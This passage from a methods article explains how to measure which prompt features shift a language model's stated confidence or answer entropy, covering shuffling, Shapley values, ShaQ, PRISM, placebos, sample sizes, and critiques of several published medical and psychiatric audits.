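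For longer documents, Nan and colleagues had a language model choose a small set of factors that do not overlap and together cover what the task needs, then summarise the document under each. They divided a hospital discharge note into eight factors. These factors are easy to swap or remove, but the audited model then reads summaries instead of the original note. The extraction also varies between runs, so much that for one long report Nan and colleagues repeated it ten times and averaged the results.

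Cues are easy to remove because the evaluator wrote them, but removing one also shortens the prompt. To separate the effect of a cue's content from the effect of an extra sentence, the evaluator needs a third version of the prompt with a neutral sentence in the cue's place, such as one giving the day of the appointment.

Changes in wording or order leave the correct answer the same, so they count as cues under the definition used here, but their effects can be large. In *The Power of Order* (2026), researchers searched for a harmful way to rearrange a table without changing its contents. The arrangement they found cut the model's attention to the cell identifying the correct row by more than a factor of four, though an ordinary reordering may do much less. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) tested language models on screening for chronic kidney disease. With the same fields in the same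 list format, Mistral-7B had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when the prompt was written as an instruction and 0.50, no better than guessing, when it was written as a chat. An evaluator who isn't testing format or order should therefore keep both identical in the two versions of each prompt, and vary them between prompts so that the result does not depend on one layout.

### A patient who cannot exist

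Replacing a whole field with a real value can still produce a nonsensical prompt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a model's confidence about the cause of a headache depends on whether the patient is pregnant.

| Field | Patient A | Patient B | Patient A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | female | male |
| Age | 71 | 29 | 71 |
| Pregnancy | no | 31 weeks | 31 weeks |
| Blood pressure | 158/96 | 152/98 | 158/96 |
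| Complaint | headache | headache | headache |

The model might ignore the pregnancy as a typing error, treat the recorded sex as an error, or become less confident because the whole record looks unreliable. None of these reactions shows how much pregnancy affects the model's confidence about real patients.

Impossible records created by shuffling can dominate a feature's score. If a hospital has 1,000 records, half of them of women and 100 of them of pregnant women, shuffling the pregnancy field gives about 50 of the pregnancies to men. Suppose the model's stated confidence falls from 85% to 50% for those 50 men and does not change for anyone else. The mean absolute change is then 1.75 percentage points, all of it from the records of pregnant men.

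### The critique of shuffling dependent features

Hooker and Mentch (2019) also use the example of pregnant men in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*. They argue that permutation methods can be highly misleading when features depend on one another, because shuffling forces the model to extrapolate.

One test used an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. A correct ranking by weight would rank all five equally. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression produced the correct ranking. When all the features were independent, the rankings from all three kinds of model agreed.

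A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but the irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, so the training points lie close to a diagonal line. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters them over the whole square, including empty corners such as the one where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. In those corners, each tree in the forest uses an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on how it happened to split the data. Some trees' predictions therefore change with $x_2$, and the forest appears to rely on an irrelevant feature. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions in the empty corners vary widely from one training run to the next.

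An evaluator shouldn't assume that a language model is safe from this problem. The model didn't learn from the hospital's table, so combinations missing from the table aren't gaps in its training in quite the same sense. But it has broad knowledge of which facts go together, and it can react to a contradiction that a forest would process like any other numbers.

Hooker and Mentch describe several remedies. One is the conditional shuffle. Others remove or shuffle the feature and retrain the model, so that the new model never has to extrapolate. In their simulation, all of these remedies gave similar rankings, with lower scores for correlated features. In bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation importance but quite unimportant after retraining.

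An outside evaluator cannot retrain a frontier model, so the remaining options are conditional replacement, such as exchanging pregnancy status only among women of similar age, and joint replacement of features that belong together. Conditional replacement always gives an Entropy-PFI of zero, so the evaluator must combine it with the absolute entropy change or the total effect.

These replacements can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a perfect predictor adds two features, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.9. The scores below are increases in squared error.

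| Replacement | Score |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one feature freely | 2.00 |
| Replace one feature with a value typical of the other | 0.38 |
| Shuffle both features together, as a pair | 7.60 |

The free shuffle measures how strongly the prediction responds to one feature. The conditional replacement measures what that feature adds once the other is known. The joint shuffle measures the pair's contribution, which can't be worked out from the separate scores. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling correlated features together, then retraining the model, the most reliable check they know for importance that separate scores miss when features are correlated.

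A practical rule is to group fields whenever swapping them separately could produce a contradiction. Sex, age and pregnancy belong together, as do a drug and its dose, or a test result and its unit. The score then applies to the whole group and cannot show which field mattered. The group can also contradict fields outside it. For example, a male patient might receive a pregnant woman's sex, age and pregnancy status but keep his own history of prostate disease. Adding that history to the group fixes this contradiction, but if the group grows to include the whole record, the score cannot show which part mattered. The evaluator has to stop adding fields before then, read a sample of the altered records, and report how many are impossible.

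Entropy-ICE curves need similar care. Hooker and Mentch draw each individual's curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible for that individual. They advise against averaging only the solid parts, because that average would mix in the effects of other features.

### Explaining the wrong model

An evaluator can avoid impossible prompts by fitting a simpler model and explaining that instead. But that explanation describes the simpler model, which may rely on different features than the language model does.

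Kabir and Munira's kidney study contains this error. Their main dataset covered 284 people in Bangladesh, of whom 112 had early-stage disease. They obtained the probabilities of the tokens "0" and "1" from five language models and converted them into a probability of disease, so they had the output that a direct test needs. But to find out which risk factors the models relied on, they trained a "surrogate" model on the same dataset and applied SHAP to that. They then presented the surrogate's rankings as the language models' own and concluded that these models emphasise widely known risk factors such as diabetes, anaemia and obesity.

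The rankings are also hard to use because the paper's text and table don't match. According to the text, diabetes ranks first for Llama-3 and Qwen-3, but in the table it ranks first for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3. Obesity ranks highest for Gemma-2 according to the text, but for Llama-3 in the table.

A surrogate is worth considering only if it reproduces the language model's outputs, and Kabir and Munira don't mention checking this when they describe their ranking method. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the two models use the same inputs. In the clinic example, the blood test and the scan always agree. A language model could use only the blood test, while a surrogate fitted to its outputs used only the scan. Their outputs would match for every patient, but SHAP would correctly show that the surrogate relied on the scan. A surrogate trained on the fields also has no input for the prompt's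 format, and changing the format lowered Mistral's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.50.

The direct test was feasible, since ten shuffles of each of the nine features that Kabir and Munira ranked would have taken 25,844 one-token responses per language model, including one for each original record. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), researchers did apply SHAP to the language model itself, and separately to a conventional model for comparison. They also asked the language model to explain its predictions, then checked the explanations against the SHAP results. They were right to trust the SHAP results more, because a model's account of what it relied on is just another output.

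### Shapley values for entropy

Total effects count an interaction more than once, as they did for the notes from two colleagues. Shapley values divide the whole effect into parts that add up to it.

To calculate them, start with none of the features known and add them one at a time in a random order. Record how much each addition changes some quantity $v$, and average over all the orders. With $d$ features and $S$ for the set already known, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

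$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is called the value function. In standard SHAP it is the model's average prediction, which can miss features that matter only for uncertainty. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues give the example of an outcome with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Standard SHAP gives all the credit to $X$ and none to $Z$, although $Z$ determines how uncertain the prediction should be. They propose the entropy of the outcome given the known features:

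$$v_H(S, x) = H(Y \mid x_S)$$

A feature with a negative Shapley value then reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

They also define a second value function, $v_{H^*}$, that is easily confused with $v_H$. The evaluator computes $v_H$ by averaging the outcome probabilities over the unknown features and then taking the entropy. For $v_{H^*}$, the evaluator first takes the entropy of the model's prediction on each complete input, then averages those entropies. Suppose a model is certain of disease when a scan is positive and of health when it is negative, and half of the scans are positive. Before the scan result is known, $v_H$ is 0.693 nats because disease and health are equally likely, but $v_{H^*}$ is 0 because the model is certain on every complete record. The scan's Shapley value is therefore −0.693 with $v_H$ and 0 with $v_{H^*}$.

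An evaluator needs $v_H$ to find out what determines the answer and $v_{H^*}$ to find out what makes the model more or less certain. $v_{H^*}$ uses the same entropies as Entropy-PFI.

With $v_{H^*}$, Shapley values show the effect of the two notes. The mean entropy is 0.436 nats when at most one note is known. If both notes endorse the diagnosis, knowing both reduces it to 0.199. The fall of 0.237 is divided equally, so each note has a Shapley value of −0.119. When the notes differ, each has a value of +0.119. The values still average to zero over the randomised test, so the evaluator has to average their absolute values.

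Shapley values also depend on what replaces an unknown feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish between using a fixed reference value, draws from the population, and draws that fit the known features. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Compared with a reference of (0, 0), each input contributes ½. Compared with (1, 0), the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Both results are correct for their respective references. Drawing from the population can also recreate impossible combinations such as the pregnant man, so Shapley values do not avoid Hooker and Mentch's objection.

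A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output. When a model's responses vary, an evaluator needs to collect several for each prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) recommends comparing the distributions of those responses, because a single pair of responses may differ by chance.

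### ShaQ: entropy from ambiguous phrases

Lee and colleagues adapted this approach to free text in a method called ShaQ. Its features are ambiguous spans, and making a feature known means clarifying it. The method works as follows:

1. A language model finds the ambiguous spans in the prompt.
2. A second model role writes several clarifications of each span. Lee and colleagues used three.
3. The model under study answers the prompt under every combination of clarifications, five times each.
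4. A further role groups all the answers by meaning in one pass, so that every later entropy uses the same groups.
5. For each set of spans, the procedure holds their clarifications fixed, mixes the answers across the clarifications of the other spans, takes the entropy of the mixture, and averages over the fixed clarifications.
6. The fall in this average entropy as spans are added gives the Shapley values.

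In a constructed example, a user asks a model, "Can the child take this dose?" The child could be 2 or 15 years old, and the dose could be for one sitting or for a whole day. The model answers "no" only for a 2-year-old taking the dose in one sitting, so averaging over the four combinations equally gives a 25% chance of "no".

| Clarified spans | Average answer entropy (nats) | Fall from the start |
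|---|---|---|
| none | 0.562 | 0 |
| "the child" | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| "this dose" | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| both | 0 | 0.562 |

Each span reduces the entropy by 0.216 nats if clarified first and by 0.347 if clarified second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.281, and the two values add up to 0.562. Leave-one-out, a simpler alternative, measures only the effect of clarifying a span last. It would give each span 0.347, for a total of 0.693, which is more than the entropy to be explained.

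Because step 5 reuses the same answers, the distribution with a span unclarified is always the average of the distributions with it clarified. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy, so clarifying a span can't appear to raise average uncertainty, as it sometimes would if the evaluator sampled each set separately.

The same step limits what ShaQ can show about a model. Its starting entropy comes from the clarified prompts, not from answers to the original one. If the model always assumes the child is 15, it answers "yes" to the original question every time, so its answer entropy is 0, but ShaQ would still report 0.562 nats. This is a reasonable measure of how ambiguous the question is, but not of how uncertain the model was when it answered.

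ShaQ also combines clarifications without checking that they are consistent. Lee and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a man in a suit who walks into "the bank", and note that if the man is a robber, the bank is not a riverbank. But ShaQ generates the clarifications of each span independently, so it can still combine "robber" with "riverbank". Lee and colleagues suggest adding a check that removes inconsistent combinations.

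Lee and colleagues tested whether ShaQ's total separates ambiguous from unambiguous inputs in AmbiEnt and AmbigQA. AmbiEnt contains pairs of sentences whose logical relation may depend on how they are interpreted, and AmbigQA contains factual questions. The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous input scores higher than a random unambiguous one, so guessing would score 50%.

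| Method | AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini | AmbigQA, GPT-4 | AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaQ | 77.7 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Clarifying the whole input at once | 55.4 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 49.0 | 50.4 | – |

On AmbiEnt, ShaQ's lead over the alternatives is far larger than the standard error of its figure, which is roughly four points with 150 examples. On AmbigQA, its advantage is small and depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, clarifying the whole input did slightly better.

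These tests provide little evidence about whether ShaQ assigns uncertainty to the right phrases, because neither dataset has labels for individual spans. The total that ShaQ used in the table is the starting entropy minus the entropy with everything clarified. It can be computed without Shapley values, and any division that adds up to it would give the same AUROC. A variant that uses only the largest Shapley value in each input provides better evidence. It scored 77.8 on AmbiEnt, and 81.3 on the inputs where ShaQ had found at least two spans.

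Small samples also inflate the scores. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time regardless of the clarification. With one span, three clarifications and five answers for each, ShaQ would on average attribute about 0.08 nats of uncertainty to the input, although the true value is 0. Entropy estimated from five answers is further below the true value than entropy estimated from all 15 answers combined, and this difference is mistaken for an effect of the span.

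In another test, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite ambiguous questions after seeing each method's scores. Entropy fell by 0.0389 with ShaQ and by 0.0330 with the next-best method, semantic entropy for the whole question. The rewrites changed an average of 5.5 words with ShaQ and 6.5 with the other method. The paper's averages are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, so a difference of 0.006 in entropy is weak evidence that locating the ambiguity helps.

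### Answers with several parts

A medical model may give a diagnosis and a treatment, and a feature can affect how the two depend on each other without affecting the uncertainty of either. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of attributing entropy when an output has parts $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$. These use the entropy of each part alone, of each part given the earlier parts, or of the whole output. Koenen and colleagues average entropies over complete inputs, as $v_{H^*}$ does.

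Entropy obeys a chain rule: the entropy of a whole output equals the entropy of its first part, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. Shapley values are linear, which means that the value for a sum is the sum of the values. Koenen and colleagues combine these facts to prove that

$$\phi_j^{\text{joint}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_j^{(t \mid <t)}$$

where $\phi_j^{(t \mid <t)}$ is feature $j$'s Shapley value for part $t$ given the earlier parts. Attributions for the parts taken alone do not generally add up in this way. The amount by which their sum exceeds the joint value is the feature's effect on the dependence between the parts.

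Suppose a model is uncertain between two diagnoses and between two treatments. It chooses each independently with 50% probability when a certain field is missing from the record, but always chooses the treatment that matches its diagnosis when the field is present.

| Entropy (nats) | Without the field | With the field |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Treatment alone | 0.693 | 0.693 |
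| Treatment, given the diagnosis | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both together | 1.386 | 0.693 |

An audit of each part alone would show no effect. Stated confidence would also miss the effect if the evaluator asked about the diagnosis and the treatment separately, since a calibrated model would give 50% each time. Asking for the probability that both are right could reveal the field's effect. If each diagnosis has one matching treatment, that probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

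Koenen and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four features, one of which affected only the correlation between the outputs. That feature's attribution was exactly zero when they treated the outputs separately, but in the case they examined, it had the largest negative attribution when they accounted for the dependence between outputs. Their other experiments used forecasts of bicycle rentals and electricity demand, and none used a language model. The entropy of the whole output is also much harder to estimate for long text, so the evaluator would have to reduce a response to a few parts with a limited number of options.

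### Shapley values for stated confidence

ShaQ attributes answer entropy, and replacing the entropy in step 5 with the model's stated confidence would not work. If the evaluator averages stated confidence over all the clarifications, the average is the same whichever spans are fixed, so every Shapley value is zero. The same cancellation makes Entropy-PFI zero in a randomised test. ShaQ avoids this only because the entropy of a mixture differs from the average entropy of its components.

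Three things would have to change. First, the evaluator must choose the features, because a model that selects ambiguous phrases would omit a clear line about a senior doctor. Second, the confidence must refer to one fixed claim, such as "this patient will have a stroke", because a clarification can change the answer. Third, the value function must either describe one prompt or measure variation.

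For one prompt, $v(S)$ can be the average log-odds of the stated confidence when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others are replaced. In the single-cue example, stated confidence is 0.95 with the line about the senior doctor and 0.60 without it. The line's Shapley value is 2.54 if the baseline is a prompt without the line, and 1.27 if the baseline is a population in which half of the prompts have it. For a whole test set, $v(S)$ can be the variance in stated confidence that the features in $S$ explain. Each of the two colleagues' notes then gets half of the total variance.

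Nan and colleagues' method, PRISM, already uses the log-odds of stated probabilities. It takes one factor, such as "Age = 79", and a random set of the other factors, then prompts the model for the probability of the event with and without that factor in the same query. The average difference in log-odds over several random sets estimates the factor's Shapley value. Adding all the Shapley values to a base rate gives a new probability. For records, PRISM fills missing fields from a reference patient, such as a 40-year-old man without hypertension or heart disease in the stroke task.

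One of their stroke cases was an 82-year-old woman who smoked and had hypertension and heart disease.

| Step | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 1% | −4.60 |
| Hypertension | +1.64 |
| Age 82 | +1.17 |
| Smoking | +0.85 |
| Heart disease | +0.66 |
| Female | −0.08 |
| Total, a probability of 41% | −0.36 |

PRISM often produced better predictions than asking the model for a probability directly. On census data, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC rose from 79.5% with one direct answer to 85.1% with PRISM. On stroke data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was slightly lower with PRISM, at 82.6% compared with 83.6%.

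An audit should explain the confidence that the model's user sees. For one hospital patient, the model directly stated a 35% chance of readmission, while PRISM arrived at 79%. PRISM's eight contributions explain the 79%, but a user would have seen the 35%. To fix this, the evaluator can start with the reference prompt, restore one feature at a time until the prompt is the original, and record the model's stated confidence for each version. The changes then add up to the difference between the confidence for the reference prompt and the number the user saw. The evaluator should also put each version in a separate conversation. PRISM's side-by-side comparison may reduce noise, but it shows the model exactly which feature is under test.

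With an open-weight model, the evaluator can detect changes that rounding hides. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares the model's internal scores for high and low confidence numbers just before it writes one. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 for a small Qwen model and 0.73 for a small Llama model. According to the paper, the measure is a proxy for stated confidence, not epistemic uncertainty.

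### Choosing between shuffling and Shapley values

The number of prompts needed to compute exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Five cues that are each present or absent require 32 versions of every input (the fully crossed design), and 20 cues require 1,048,576. Restoring features one at a time in a sample of random orders takes fewer prompts. With ten features and ten orders, it takes up to 92 prompts per input, compared with 11 for swapping each feature once.

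| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One cue, present or absent | Insert it and remove it | With a single feature, the Shapley value is the same difference |
| Many randomised cues, to find the ones that matter | Shuffle each and compute the total effect | Interactions count, at a cost of one more prompt per cue and input |
| Fields that depend on each other | Swap them as a group, or replace them conditionally | Shapley values need equally careful replacements and cost more |
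| A few interacting cues whose shares must add up | Shapley values of the variance | Total effects count each interaction more than once |
| One record whose stated confidence needs explaining | Shapley values in log-odds, with a named reference | The contributions add up to the difference from the reference |
| A question with several unclear phrases | ShaQ, with a check for inconsistent clarifications | A clarification's effect can depend on the other phrases |
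| An answer with several parts | Joint entropy, with Shapley values for each part given the earlier ones | Scores for separate parts miss changes in how they fit together |

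## Running the test, and what published audits found

Suppose an evaluator has a medical model that gives a diagnosis and a stated confidence, a set of test cases, and ten features to check, including the line about the senior doctor. The evaluator wants to find every feature that shifts the stated confidence by 0.02 (two percentage points) or more on average, so they run several versions of each case and compare them case by case.

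| Version of each case | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | The reference for the other versions |
| Original, run again | Shows how much stated confidence varies by chance |
| Placebo edit, such as a line giving the day of the appointment | Shows the effect of editing the prompt at all |
| Planted cue with a known effect | Shows whether the audit would detect a real effect |
| One version for each feature | Shows the effect of that feature |

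### How many cases the test needs

Comparing versions of the same case removes the differences between easy and hard cases. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.25 across cases. If the evaluator inserted the line in one group of cases and compared them with a separate group, detecting a shift of 0.02 would take about 2,450 cases in each group. With paired versions, only the standard deviation of the differences within pairs matters. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ,

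$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is that standard deviation. If σ is 0.15, the test needs 442 cases. All ten features can share one set of originals, so the run takes 11 × 442 = 4,862 calls before any repeats, placebos or planted cues.

Testing ten features also raises the risk of a false finding. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then has to pass at 0.5%, so detecting a real effect takes more cases.

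| Smallest shift to detect | Cases, uncorrected | Cases, corrected for ten features | Calls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 120 | 1,320 |
| 0.02 | 442 | 749 | 8,239 |
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 2,996 | 32,956 |

These figures depend on σ, which the evaluator has to estimate from a pilot. An estimate of 0.15 from a 50-case pilot is compatible with a true σ from about 0.125 to 0.187. Over that range, the uncorrected test needs between about 310 and 690 cases, so it is safer to plan for the upper end.

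If new cases are available, adding them makes an average shift more precise with fewer calls than repeating each prompt. Suppose the stated confidence for one prompt varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each difference is between two replies, so chance variation contributes 0.005 to its variance. The total variance of the differences is 0.15², or 0.0225, so the other 0.0175 comes from the feature affecting some cases more than others. Repeating every version five times would reduce only the 0.005, to 0.001. The evaluator would then need 363 cases instead of 442, but 19,965 calls instead of 4,862.

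An evaluator who uses repeats should average them within each case before testing. In this example, treating 50 cases with five repeats each as 250 separate cases would give a standard error of 0.009 instead of the correct 0.019.

### The noise floor

Random variation inflates absolute changes in stated confidence, as it does for entropy. With *s* for the standard deviation between repeats and *r* for the number of repeats the evaluator averages, a feature with no effect has an expected absolute change of

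$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi r}}$$

if the variation is roughly normal. For *s* = 0.05 and one reply per version, this noise floor is 0.056, nearly three times the shift that the evaluator wants to find. Five repeats lower it to 0.025 and 20 repeats to 0.013. The second run of the originals measures the floor directly, without assuming a normal distribution.

Subtracting the floor understates a small effect. If a feature raised confidence by exactly 0.02 in every case, the mean absolute change would rise only from 0.056 to 0.059, so subtraction would give 0.003. Squared changes work better here too. Their mean would be 0.0054 with the feature and 0.0050 without it, and the square root of the difference is 0.02.

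### Choosing a placebo

Running the same prompt twice measures only the randomness in the replies, but even an edit without relevant content can shift stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues began their prompts with short remarks expressing approval, criticism or something irrelevant. All three kinds raised average stated confidence, and approval raised it most. If the line about the senior doctor raises confidence by 0.05 and a line about the day of the appointment raises it by 0.03, only 0.02 is due to what the doctor's line says. The evaluator should use several such neutral lines, in the same position as the cue, in case one of them has an effect of its own.

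Some edits that look harmless make poor placebos. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) generated clinical notes from the records of children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. Reordering the sentences made the language models' diagnoses markedly worse, even though the content stayed the same. They measured diagnoses, not stated confidence, but an edit that changes the diagnosis can hardly serve as a baseline for confidence in it.

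Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), language models had to identify a writer's native language from a text. GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.9% on the original texts, 85.1% after minimal manual grammar corrections, 64.9% after a language model corrected the grammar, and 28.7% after a language model paraphrased the text. Fixing a spelling mistake would probably be a reasonable placebo for a medical question, but in this task it removes evidence of the writer's native language.

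The placebo must also go through the same selection as the cue. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) follows this rule in an experiment on features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity. Suppressing selected features lowered the entropy of a Llama model's output by 0.62 and raised its accuracy by 1.1%. The comparison suppressed the same number of random features in each layer, screened by the same criterion, which required accuracy to hold and entropy to fall. Likewise, an evaluator who tries 50 wordings of a cue and reports the strongest should compare it with the strongest of 50 placebos.

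### Planting a cue with a known effect

If an audit finds no effect, the model may have ignored the feature, or part of the audit may not be working. To help tell which, the evaluator can plant a cue, such as an instruction to state a confidence ten points lower than the model otherwise would. The measured shift should then be close to −0.10. If it is −0.04, the model may have followed the instruction only some of the time, or the software may be misreading "8/10" or returning stored replies to earlier prompts. An instruction to lower confidence works better than one to raise it, because a stated confidence of 95% cannot rise by ten points.

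An instruction tests only whether the audit can record a change. The evaluator has to plant evidence, such as a biopsy result that rules out the diagnosis, to test whether the model's stated confidence responds to it. The evaluator then knows which way the confidence should move, but not how far. If the model gives the same diagnosis and still states 95%, it means little that the senior doctor's line had no effect, because that model's confidence may not respond to anything.

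The corrected design has 14 versions of each of the 749 cases, including the second run of the originals, one placebo and one planted cue, for a total of 10,486 calls. At the prices and prompt lengths assumed earlier, this costs about $577 on GPT-6 Astra. Running everything five times would cost about $2,900.

### Many features and their ranking

Holm's procedure protects against false findings just as well as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real effects. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by ten, the next with 0.05 divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03. The first three are below their thresholds of 0.0050, 0.0056 and 0.0063, but the fourth is above 0.0071, so the evaluator can report three features, compared with two under Bonferroni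 and five without any correction.

A ranking of the features needs its own correction because it implies an order for every pair of them. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) show how unstable rankings can be in *Confident Feature Ranking*. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations from bicycle rental data and ranked the features by Shapley values. The most common ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, which differed in where it placed two features, appeared in 29.1%.

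Their remedy is to compare every pair of features with a paired test, correct all the p-values together, and count each feature's significant wins and losses. In an audit with ten features, if a feature significantly beats six others and loses to none, its true rank is between first and fourth. These intervals hold for all features at once with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can still rely on them after picking out the top few.

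### Replies without a usable number

Models do not always state a readable confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats this as a separate failure and leaves out prompt variants for which too few replies contained a readable number. Dropping only the unreadable replies can create a false effect. Suppose a model states 0.90 on 80 cases and 0.50 on 20, for an average of 0.82. A cue then makes it give no number in ten of the cases where it would have stated 0.50. The average of the remaining replies rises by 0.036 to 0.856, although no stated number has changed. Comparing only the 90 complete pairs gives the correct shift of zero, but the evaluator must separately report that the cue stopped the model from giving a number in ten cases.

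### Irrelevant details in psychiatric profiles

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether irrelevant details change language models' estimates of a psychiatric patient's risk of hospitalisation. They generated 50 synthetic profiles with 15 baseline features each, such as the current diagnosis. They then added up to 50 more details, such as eye colour and favourite season, in random batches of five. Four models scored all 11 versions of each profile under four prompt styles, five times each, for a total of 44,000 runs. Panda and colleagues averaged each set of five scores and took the absolute difference from the average for the patient's original profile.

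This measure has a noise floor of about half the standard deviation between repeats. Panda and colleagues did not report a second run of the original profiles, which would have measured it. One of their main findings was that the first five details caused the largest shift and later batches added less, but a model that ignored every detail and varied only by chance would produce the same pattern. The original profile would differ from itself by zero, by definition, and every other version would differ from it by the noise floor. Repeating the originals would have added 4,000 runs, or 9%.

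The noise floor is less likely to explain shifts that keep growing as details accumulate. Panda and colleagues tested for this growth separately for each model and prompt style and obtained the following p-values.

| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgement | Human impact | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |
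| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Only ten of the 16 p-values are below 0.05, and only eight are below the paper's own corrected threshold of about 0.004, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the added details had a statistically significant effect across all models and prompts. The evidence is strong for GPT-4o mini, fairly strong for Llama, and weak for Gemini. Even for GPT-4o mini, the replies might just become more random as the profile gets longer. Panda and colleagues could check this using the five repeats at each length.

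Some of the added details are also not cues in the sense used here. Whether the patient exercises and the patient's relationship status, for example, could reasonably affect a psychiatric risk estimate. Because the details were added in random batches, the main analysis cannot show which of them mattered.

The models output a weight for each detail, such as −0.2 for liking vegetables and +0.5 for having a driving licence. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that these weights matched the details' real influence. The logical and clinical styles also required the weights to add up exactly to the score, which may have made the models more likely to give every detail some weight.

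### Rewording the prompt

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much ten kinds of confidence estimate, including stated confidence, change when only the wording of the prompt changes. They used 11 models and 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets. Each model answered under ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question", and then received a separate question about its confidence. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness. The paper's robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the wordings.

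| What they reworded | Robustness of stated confidence | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer (10 versions) | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| Question about confidence (7 versions) | 0.913 | 0.087 |

Rewording the instruction to answer had little effect, probably because the answer usually stayed the same and the model then received nearly the same question about its confidence. Rewording the confidence question had about six times the effect. Some of its seven versions used a different numerical scale, and two offered a list of 13 phrases, which the researchers converted into numbers. The conversion accounts for some of the variation, because "almost certain" counts as 0.95. A model that gives 100% when asked for a number automatically loses five points when it has to choose a phrase.

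A standard deviation of 0.087 is more than four times the shift of 0.02 the evaluator is looking for, so every version of a case must use the same question about confidence. The result then applies only to that wording. Running some cases with a second wording would show whether a cue's effect depends on how the question is phrased. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a different wording changed the measured overconfidence by less than 0.10 for four of five models, and all five remained overconfident. A large overall bias can persist under a rewording that would erase a shift of 0.02.

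Averages also hide some extreme cases. When asked which element named after figures in Greek mythology has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

The robustness score leaves out wordings that changed the answer, which made up 36% of the total on one question set and 12% on another. This suits a study of whether confidence stays constant when the answer stays the same. An audit should keep these cases, because changing the answer is one of the most important effects a cue can have.

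A model can also score high on robustness because its stated confidence hardly ever changes. When a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question, its stated confidence differed by only about 0.06 more than it did between equivalent answers. Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated estimator whose confidence depends on the question's difficulty but not on the answer. It had a calibration error of 0.01 and perfect stability, although it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. An audit that tests only irrelevant cues would miss this problem, which is another reason to plant evidence that should change the model's confidence.

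### Shuffling census fields

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) is the oldest of the studies and the closest to permutation importance. The researchers asked 17 language models whether people in 160,000 US census records earned more than $50,000 a year, given ten fields such as occupation, age and race. They obtained the probability both from the token probabilities of two answer options and by asking for a number.

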